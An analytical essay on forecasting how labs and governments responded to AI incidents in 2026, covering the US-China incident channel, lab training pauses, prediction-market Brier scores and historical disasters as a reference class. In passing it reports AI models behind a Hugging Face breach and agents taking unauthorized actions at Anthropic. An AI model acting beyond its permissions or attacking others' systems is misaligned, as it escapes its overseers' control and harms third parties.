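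The Global Times then quoted researchers explaining the refusal. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on pacing AI while asking for restrictions on chips, computing power and models that would slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download. These are fair points. Whatever one thinks of Beijing's politics, it is understandable that a country that is behind would dislike a slowdown that kept countries in their current positions.

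Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, went further and forecast that "no company will actually slow down." OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced partial training pauses, and OpenAI began a broader one nine days after the article appeared. Ma could reply that pausing for a few days to fix a fault doesn't count as slowing down.

Beijing's warnings about AI that month were not new either. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, already treated loss of human control over AI as a risk for developers to guard against. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, four days before OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. An outsider who first noticed Chinese safety warnings in September could easily have mistaken Beijing's existing position for a response.

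### The September summit

Xi arrived in Washington for a summit with Trump less than two weeks after the ministries' refusal. On 26 September both governments announced that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. The White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and announced that the two sides had agreed to use it, but China's State Council kept "AI". The White House also wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the State Council wrote "in November 2026".

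Nobody explained what the US-China channel was for. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. At the summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

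The summer's accidents are the obvious candidate for the shock that the American and Chinese governments were responding to. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网, proposes another. On 18 September CNN reported that, during the war with Iran that spring, an American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and had the mission called off. Two days after CNN's story, Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss trade and AI, and within the week the channel was official.

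Neither government has linked the two events, and although their order suggests a connection, the dates fit badly. On 7 September, before either the CNN story or Amodei's essay, Beijing was already saying that the two sides were in contact about AI (李, 2026, *中美将举行人工智能对话？*). Trump had also invited Xi to Washington the previous year, and officials preparing a state visit look for agreements for the leaders to sign. The near-boarding may have persuaded American officials months earlier that they needed a channel, or officials may have wanted a modest agreement for the summit and chosen AI because it was available.

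Forecasting from a single label for China would have worked badly. Suppose that on 12 September someone had asked whether China would endorse the call to slow down, and whether it would agree with the United States on a way to report AI incidents, with both questions closing at the end of the month. China did not endorse the call, but it did agree on reporting. A forecaster convinced that China was racing, who gave both a 10% chance, would have had an average Brier score of 0.41. A forecaster convinced that China wanted to cooperate, who gave both 90%, would have had the same score. Giving both 50% would have produced a better score of 0.25.

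Better forecasts were possible, since the summit was already scheduled, the two sides were already talking, and Amodei's terms were almost certain to be refused. Forecasts of 5% for acceptance of the terms and 70% for the channel would have scored about 0.05. Those numbers are easy to pick in hindsight, though, and a forecaster would have had good reasons to give the channel only 30%. For example, on 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

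The refusal and the agreement are also consistent. A slowdown on Amodei's terms would have left China behind and short of chips, whereas a channel for reporting accidents binds both sides equally, has almost no downside and leaves everyone free to build what they like. The commentary in 虎嗅网 similarly argues that a hotline deals with accidents without restricting competition. American officials had kept chip controls off the agenda for the talks, which presumably helped.

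Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who had complained of fearmongering on 14 September, said on 28 September that China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). This didn't require him to change his position, because he argued for international governance of AI on both occasions and the dialogue doesn't conflict with that.

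The same label would have failed for Washington. At the summit, Trump agreed to the channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI for competition, which made "aggressive action together" very difficult. The next two months bore out her forecast.

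### Did the November meeting happen?

The leaders met. Whether their officials held the promised AI dialogue is much less clear.

On 21 September, Bessent said that the US and China had agreed to open a hotline for AI incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. In a New York speech on 10 November, he said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue. The hotline had no public rules for staffing, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

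On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Three days later, Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

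In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account records no agreement on AI and no session of the dialogue. On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He added that the technology had some bad elements that governments had to manage carefully.

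Bessent announced the only new result. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account does not mention military AI. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

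Xi and President Biden set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House and Beijing both published that agreement. The agreement Bessent described covers far more ground, but so far it rests on an interview. Anyone settling a forecasting question on whether the two countries reached a military AI agreement in November would have to decide whether one minister's statement is enough.

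The new dialogue also has a discouraging precedent. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold a second before Biden left office. Going by that single case, it would be reasonable to expect the new dialogue to produce one meeting and then stall, although this time the leaders are meeting every couple of months. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

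As of early December, whether the dialogue met in November depends on what counts as a meeting. A forecasting question would resolve yes if it counts an hour-long conversation between the two presidents that included AI, and probably no if it requires a separate session of officials. Officials announced the incident channel in September and in November were still describing it as something they were setting up. Neither government has reported using it.

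### The cryptography findings

The latest shock is a jump in AI capability that most people cannot see. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that an unreleased Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. One was a new attack, which does not break the US standards based on lattices. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and have not published them.

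In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. Further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies replied with a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

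The government asked two rival companies to stop one narrow kind of research, and they offered to guard the results instead. This could change quickly. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can compel a lab, and a request from a security agency may in effect be an order. Restricting the findings to a few people could also lead to something close to the small team the agency wanted, without either company calling it a pause. A forecaster betting on "no pause by the end of the year" would want to know exactly who decides how the question resolves and by what method, particularly as most of the relevant facts are secret.

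The argument over the request was about how rivals would respond. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If that is right, an American pause would mainly give others time to find the same weaknesses. The NSA presumably thinks rivals are further behind, or that publicity would help them more than a pause would. Neither side has given a probability for its view.

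Chinese banks and ministries use many of the same codes as American ones, so Beijing has an obvious interest in what the labs found. But neither government has said whether an unexploited weakness would count as an incident, or whether an American official who knew of such a weakness would be expected to call Beijing.

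## What did forecasters expect, and were they right?

In March 2024 Metaculus opened a question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), on whether any of the three labs would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The combined forecast fell from 5% with 82 forecasters to 2.5% with 85, and to 0.1% by the autumn of 2025. No lab announced such a pause in time, so the forecasters were right to think one unlikely. The 2.5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0006, close to the perfect score of 0.

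An earlier Metaculus question about pauses at the same three labs, by the users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), also resolved as "no" for all three. But it is easy to score well on questions like these, and someone who knew nothing about the labs would have scored even better than the forecasters by answering "0%" to everything.

### A question that ended too early

Nine months after the Metaculus question's deadline, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models for several days. The question's criteria, as copied in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, included the sentence "The length of the pause does not matter." If the deadline had been a year later, the question would probably have resolved as "yes".

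The forecasters' 2.5% estimate covered 22 months. If they thought the chance was the same every month, they would have given about 1% for the first nine months of 2026. A 1% forecast of something that happens scores 0.98, nearly the worst score possible. Nobody asked them about 2026, and many would have raised their estimates as models began to act as agents. But their excellent score for 2024 and 2025 is little evidence that they understood when a lab would stop.

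The copied criteria come from Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Its traders gave the same event a 12% chance, which later fell to 4%. By the deadline, they were less accurate than the Metaculus forecasters, but they arguably had a more accurate view of the labs.

### Kalshi's easier question

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents amounts to a forecast of 10%. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* sets out the terms of a contract that pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind "have paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The relevant version opened in December 2024 and covers the period up to 1 January 2027.

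ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks prediction markets, listed the price at 10% on 3 June 2026. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed it at 13% on an unknown date. Eleven weeks after 3 June, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning.

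OpenAI's pause counts as a "yes" under Kalshi's terms, because the contract covers a pause on "any model" and OpenAI gave safety reasons. Anthropic's pause, which became public on 31 August, also qualifies. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported that it covered "some training and evaluations". The 10% forecast therefore scores 0.81 and the 13% forecast 0.76, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score.

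The Metaculus criteria would have excluded Anthropic's pause, which covered only its higher-risk training environments. They would probably have excluded OpenAI's August pause as well, since smaller training runs continued, though it could be argued that putting the largest planned run on hold amounts to pausing all runs above a certain size. The same forecast could therefore be judged wrong on one site and right on another.

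Some traders had noticed that the Kalshi terms were very broad. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* preserves a January 2026 comment in which a user named quinz called the question "so weird" because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. If quinz was right, labs had met the literal terms many times before anyone paid out. Anthropic arguably met them too in April, when it froze changes to its main training environments for a month, but the price was still 10% in June.

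Traders were probably forecasting only whether a lab would pause publicly enough for journalists to call it a pause. In its summary of the rules, Kalshi names The New York Times as the source that verifies the outcome, although the full terms also list the labs' own releases. If a lab paused quietly, the contract might never resolve to Yes.

Kalshi also bars the labs' employees and anyone with material nonpublic information from trading on the contract. This is a sensible rule against insider dealing, but it makes the price less accurate. Anthropic's staff knew in August that part of the company's training had stopped, so they were best placed to correct the price, but the rule barred them from trading.

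### After the pauses

Traders changed their minds quickly once labs had paused. On 10 October 2026, nine days after OpenAI resumed training, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

In June, Kalshi put the chance that any of four labs would pause at 10%, or about 0.05% a day if spread evenly over the days remaining. Four months later, Polymarket put the chance for one lab at 40%, or about 2.4% a day on the same basis. That daily rate is roughly fifty times higher, though the two markets may have defined a pause differently.

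Polymarket's 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of October may have been too high. Anthropic had one publicly known training pause in the 81 days between OpenAI's first disclosure and the Polymarket price. If pauses arrive at a steady rate, the chance of another in the next 21 days was about 23%. Traders may have had reason to go higher, since Amodei had called for a slowdown a month earlier, but they may also have been overreacting to a summer of surprises. The forecast's Brier score is 0.16 if Anthropic kept training through October and 0.36 if it did not, but neither result would show whether 40% was reasonable.

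### Treaties, promises and laws

Forecasters were also right to doubt formal cooperation. In a Metaculus contest of paired forecasts, 11 people gave a US-China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The TikTok condition was met and no treaty followed, so the 1% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.0001, where 0 is perfect.

A treaty is a very high bar, and the incident channel that the two governments agreed at their September 2026 summit would not have met it. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted that there would be no treaty without foreseeing the channel. Forecasts of smaller agreements like this one are more useful to a government planning what to offer after an accident.

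Metaculus users also gave a 10% chance that, before 2026, three or more leading labs would issue a joint commitment to constrain their AI's capabilities. The answer was "no", for a score of 0.01. It might still have been "no" in late 2026, when labs seemed more open to cooperating. Several heads of labs backed Amodei's essay in September, and OpenAI proposed joint limits in November, but neither was a joint commitment.

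Forecasters gave a high probability to only one change in how labs behave, and it was a change for the worse. On Metaculus, 35 people put a 64% chance on at least one leading lab having no internal safety team in 2026. Metaculus resolved the question as "yes", so the forecast scored 0.13. The forecast was about labs' general conduct rather than their response to a particular shock, but it suggests that Metaculus forecasters could expect change when it was towards less caution.

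Two prediction markets on US government action are open until the end of the year. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, Polymarket traders put a 31% chance on the government removing public access to another Anthropic model in 2026. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* listed a Kalshi price of 17% in June. If neither event happens, their Brier scores will be 0.10 and 0.03.

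### Forecasts made for a shock that never came

Of the forecasts so far, only the treaty pair separates the chance of a shock from the chance of a response to it, and its shock, a TikTok ban, has little to do with AI. A pair on Metaculus does this for a clearer AI shock, a model passing a test of autonomous replication (copying itself and acquiring resources without human help) before 2025. The 28 forecasters put the chance that anyone would pause training a large language model because of a dangerous capability at 3% if a model passed the test and 1% if none did.

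The forecasters expected evidence that an AI system could spread on its own to triple the chance of a pause, but only from 1% to 3%. No model passed the test in time, so Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast and scored only the 1% forecast, which was right but useful to few people.

3% looks low after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI slowed down partly because of Astra's cyberattack ability. This is a poor test of the number, because it involved a different capability, came two years later, and was also partly a response to the Hugging Face breach. But it gives forecasters reason to reconsider the view that evidence of a dangerous capability would almost never lead a lab to stop anything.

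In another pair of forecasts, 15 forecasters estimated when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, would arrive. They expected it in April 2028 if three labs did not commit before 2026 to constraining their models, and in May 2030 if the labs did. As with vitamin D, the two-year gap may exist because labs are more likely to agree to limits when progress is already slower, rather than because the limits would delay it. Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast when the labs made no commitment.

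A longer study shows why discussion does little to improve such numbers. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, against 0.12% for the sceptics, and neither group changed its view much. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

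They were forecasting how dangerous AI is, so each participant gave a single number that included their view of how labs and governments would respond but didn't show it separately. The same is true of the extinction forecasts in the institute's *Conditional Trees*. Nobody can score either study's main forecasts before 2100.

### Did they misjudge the shock or the response?

Traders who put the probability at 10% may have thought a serious accident was unlikely, or they may have expected accidents and thought labs would ignore them.

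The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a top score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models had reached 94% by September.

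People who expected weaker models would also have expected fewer models capable of breaking into other companies' systems. So part of the error in forecasting pauses probably came from underestimating capabilities, and forecasters could correct that part without learning anything new about how labs behave.

I doubt that explains the whole error, though. In the Metaculus pair of questions on replication, forecasters had to assume the dangerous capability and still gave a pause only a 3% chance. This is weak evidence, since it comes from 28 people forecasting a somewhat different event, but it is the only figure here that isolates the response.

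Todd's ranking of who forecast best may not carry over either. Company leaders made the most accurate forecasts of AI capabilities, and knowing their own plans should help them forecast their own pauses. But they also have the most to gain or lose from what others believe about those pauses. For example, a chief executive who publicly forecasts that no rival will follow a pause is also giving a reason for not pausing.

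### The scores, and the excuses for them

Six of the forecasts have an answer.

| Question | Forecast | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab pauses all training runs above a certain size before 2026 (Metaculus) | 2.5% | No | 0.0006 |
| Three labs jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 (Metaculus) | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| US-China AI treaty, given a TikTok ban or forced sale (Metaculus) | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
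| Training paused for a dangerous capability, given no replication before 2025 (Metaculus) | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| A leading lab has no internal safety team in 2026 (Metaculus) | 64% | Yes | 0.13 |
| A major lab pauses any model or research for safety before 2027 (Kalshi) | 10% | Yes, on the terms as written | 0.81 |

The average score is 0.16. Two of the six events happened, so a forecaster who knew that rate in advance and answered 33% every time would have scored 0.22. The real forecasts did better, mainly because they gave low probabilities to the four events that did not happen.

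If Kalshi counted only a complete stop as "paused", the last row would become a "no" scoring 0.01, and the average would fall to 0.025. The record looks mediocre or excellent depending on how one word is read, so neither average deserves much weight.

One defence of the forecasters is that the Kalshi pause market was thinly traded, so a trader who knew better had almost nobody to trade with. ClearMarket's June snapshot shows $4 traded in the previous day and about $5,000 since the market opened. (Longterm Wiki's copy of Kalshi's page shows a much larger volume, $27,258 by February, perhaps because it counts each contract at its $1 payout.) Kalshi and Polymarket together handle billions of dollars a month, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), which also argues that more bettors make markets more accurate.

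Thin trading may explain the exact price, but not why forecasts of a pause were low almost everywhere, including on Metaculus, where 85 people could answer for free. One of the highest figures came from the thinnest market of all, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, where three traders put the chance of a safety pause before 2027 at 25%, though the date of that forecast is unclear. The question only counts companies with a stock market value over $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. If Todd's $100 billion figure is right, at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $50 billion or more a year by July, but it is unclear whether an annualized rate would count.

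Vague terms are a better excuse, and they cause disputes even when a lot of money is at stake. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform before the end of 2025. The company then quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether it was "live", according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). A partial pause is ambiguous in the same way, and every training pause by an AI lab so far has been partial in some way. But Kalshi's terms were broad rather than obscure, and a trader who read them closely had good reason to pay more than 10 cents.

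The last excuse, that few questions have resolved, is the one I find hardest to answer. Suppose one forecaster gives every pause question 2.5% and another gives 10%. Each "no" favours the first forecaster only slightly, by 0.975 to 0.9, so it would take 29 independent "no" resolutions in a row to favour 2.5% by ten to one. A single "yes" favours the second forecaster by four to one. We cannot tell which forecaster is closer to right from a handful of questions about the same few companies, most of them asked before any lab had paused.

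## When have disasters led rival states to cooperate?

Six resolved questions about AI are too few to show how rivals respond to shocks, but governments have a much longer record of responding to other kinds of shock. In *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, Kidd (2022) asked whether their responses to Hiroshima and COVID-19 were a fair guide to what they would do after an AI event that signalled a threat to human survival.

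To forecast from a reference class, forecasters choose past cases that resemble the new one, count how often the outcome followed, and then adjust for what makes the new case different. Most people start with the adjustment. Someone who has been reading about Chernobyl expects an AI disaster to lead to a treaty, while someone who has been reading about Sputnik expects a race. Counting first makes both of them consider both cases.

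A disaster counts here as leading to cooperation if the main rivals reach a binding agreement in response to it within two years. The two-year limit is arbitrary, and it affects the count.

### Seven famous shocks

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year Congress founded NASA and passed a law to fund science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled. The two countries did not agree on rules for space until the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

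The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate. The Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which American intelligence had judged unlikely a month earlier. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both countries went on testing underground. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the crisis gave them a reason to finish.

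On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators rewrote their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments studied reports on the accident and changed some of their practices, but they did not negotiate a treaty on reactor accidents. A convention on protecting nuclear material opened for signature in March 1980, but it dealt mainly with theft and negotiators had been working on it since 1977, so it doesn't count as a response to the accident.

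Chernobyl produced treaties faster than any other case here. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across much of Europe, and Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One obliges states to warn others about accidents whose radiation may cross borders, the other covers emergency help, and neither limits which reactors a state may build. The warning convention came into force a month after its adoption and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

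In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light, was falling steeply over Antarctica each spring. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in fridges and spray cans. It is often called the most successful environmental treaty, but it came 28 months after the report, so it misses the 24-month cutoff used here.

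The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Six months later the IAEA's members endorsed a voluntary action plan. Switzerland then proposed amending a nuclear safety treaty, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

COVID-19 killed many millions of people, but governments did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021, nearly two years after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency. They adopted one on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but states cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them (WHO, May 2026). In September 2026, one of the treaty's original negotiators warned against losing momentum (*Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, Health Policy Watch, 2026). By November, the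 target for finishing the annex was May 2027 (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, WHO, 2026).

### What separated the cases

Five conditions seem to help a shock produce an agreement: rivals already belong to an institution that can bring them together, they agree on the cause, the harm crosses borders, somebody has a solution ready, and the politics favour a deal. The judgements in this table are rough, and several are debatable.

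| Shock | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Ready solution | Favourable politics | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | No | Yes | None | Only for racing | No | No |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Test ban talks | Yes | None, but a shared fear | Yes | Yes | After 8 and 9 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | IAEA | Yes | No | Mostly domestic | No | No |
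| Ozone hole, 1985 | UN Environment Programme | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Late | After 28 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 5 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA | Yes | Little | Partly | No | No |
| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO | Disputed | Yes | Partly | No | After 64 months, not in force |

Chernobyl is the only case that clearly met all five conditions. Both Cold War blocs belonged to the IAEA, which had already issued voluntary guidelines on warning neighbours and on emergency help, so negotiators could turn existing texts into treaties. The IAEA was also available after Three Mile Island, but no other country had suffered much harm. In the COVID-19 pandemic, an institution was in place and the harm was worldwide, but scientists and governments still argue about where the virus came from, and rich countries put their own vaccine supplies first.

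Governments agreed to costly cuts in CFCs before scientists had proved that the chemicals caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). The proof came in March 1988, six months after governments adopted the treaty. The agreement suggests that a clear cause, though helpful, is not essential for cooperation.

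It is also unclear how much the ozone hole contributed to the treaty. On 22 March 1985, before anyone had published the discovery of the hole, a conference in Vienna authorised another conference to adopt a protocol on CFCs, "if possible in 1987". The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published this decision in the conference's Final Act, in *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). UNEP had been laying the groundwork since 1975, according to its *Vienna Convention at 40*. A forecaster who had never heard of the ozone hole could have used this schedule to predict when the Montreal conference would take place, but would have found it much harder to predict that the conference would succeed.

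The United States did not settle its position until three months before the Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials trying to weaken that position. President Reagan's economic advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut in CFCs were about 100 times the costs. On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had sided with the State Department on every disputed point.

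On 18 June the president himself had not decided whether the United States would back a strong treaty, so no amount of information about his intentions would have settled the question. It was reasonable to lean towards yes, since officials expected American courts to force cuts in CFCs even without a treaty, and a treaty would at least make foreign competitors cut theirs too. But people mostly judge whether the condition of "favourable politics" was met after they know the outcome.

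Seven cases are also too few to test the list. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so almost any list of five plausible conditions could be made to fit seven cases. The list is useful for reminding a forecaster what to check, but nobody has tested it on cases that were not used to draw it up.

### Why a crisis opens the door to whatever is ready

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an account of why some crises change policy. He described three streams that usually develop separately: problems that people are worried about, solutions that experts work on for years whether or not anyone is listening, and politics, such as the public mood and who holds office. Policy changes when the three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so much depends on people who already have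 a proposal and can present it as a solution to the current problem.

The plans available at the time help to explain the American response to Sputnik. Vannevar Bush, who ran American science during the Second World War, had proposed a National Science Foundation with a first-year budget of $33.5 million, but Congress gave it only $3.5 million in its first full year. When Sputnik frightened the public, his allies had a plan ready, but nobody had a comparable plan for sharing space with the Soviet Union.

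The plan that a government adopts after a disaster may also have little to do with the problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of September 11, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. The best guide to what Washington would do after an AI disaster may therefore be the proposals that officials have ready today, which include tighter chip controls as well as the incident channel.

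### What an AI warning shot would have to do

Many people who hope for a warning shot want governments to restrain AI development, not just sign an information-sharing treaty. A shock must meet more conditions to achieve that. It must come early enough to leave time for a response and disrupt ordinary life in a way that people feel. It must be unexpected, and it must be sudden, because people get used to harms that grow gradually. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, rather than decide that they need better AI.

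The last two tests are the hardest to meet. If someone used an AI model to design a virus, investigators might never be able to show it; the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Even if they could, companies would point out that AI also helps to develop vaccines. An impressive AI weapon would probably make other armies want one.

Blame is easier to assign for cyberattacks, since developers can sometimes trace an attack to their own models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. But attacks on infrastructure are no longer surprising. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, made a much deeper impression because drivers queued for petrol, although the hackers never touched the pipeline's controls. An AI-driven attack on that scale might well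 produce a backlash, but it might also produce a rush to buy AI for defence. Anthropic recommended using AI for defence when it disclosed the 2025 spying campaign.

None of these shocks clearly passes every test, so an adequate response may never come. *Will there be warning shots?* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that an AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster is not the kind its authors fear most, so people might fix the clumsy system and carry on. It also notes that after COVID-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though few laboratories do it and a laboratory leak was a possible cause of the pandemic.

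The paper, written in August 2025, calls for a halt to development of the most capable AI, which is a very demanding standard for an adequate response. It describes the world's reaction to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug. That description no longer fits after the labs' pauses in 2026, although no government has limited training.

### The count, done several ways

In two of the seven cases, rivals reached a binding agreement within two years, after the Cuban missile crisis and after Chernobyl. Dividing two by seven gives 29%. With so few cases it is safer to use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance as

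(k + 1) / (n + 2),

where k is the number of times the outcome followed and n is the number of cases. The rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It stops a forecaster who has seen no treaties in three cases from concluding that treaties are impossible, because it gives 20% instead of zero. Here it gives (2 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 33%.

That figure is very uncertain. Even if the seven cases were a fair sample, the same assumptions would imply a 90% chance that the true rate is between 11% and 60%.

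Commonly cited cases such as Chernobyl and the ozone hole are not a fair sample. People remember them partly because treaties followed, and writers on warning shots choose cases their readers will recognise. A fairer list would include shocks that people cite less often because less came of them. Six more, chosen by similar guesswork, are the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor in England, the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014.

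None of the six cases produced a binding agreement between rivals within two years. SARS missed that limit by two months, as WHO's members adopted stronger binding health regulations in May 2005, 26 months after WHO issued its global alert. Adding the six cases lowers the estimate to (2 + 1) / (13 + 2), or 20%.

The number of successes depends on what counts as an agreement. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl required states to warn one another of accidents but did not restrict reactors. If only limits on the dangerous activity itself count, the test ban is the one success among these cases.

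| Cases | What counts | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven famous shocks | Any binding agreement within 30 months | 3 | 44% |
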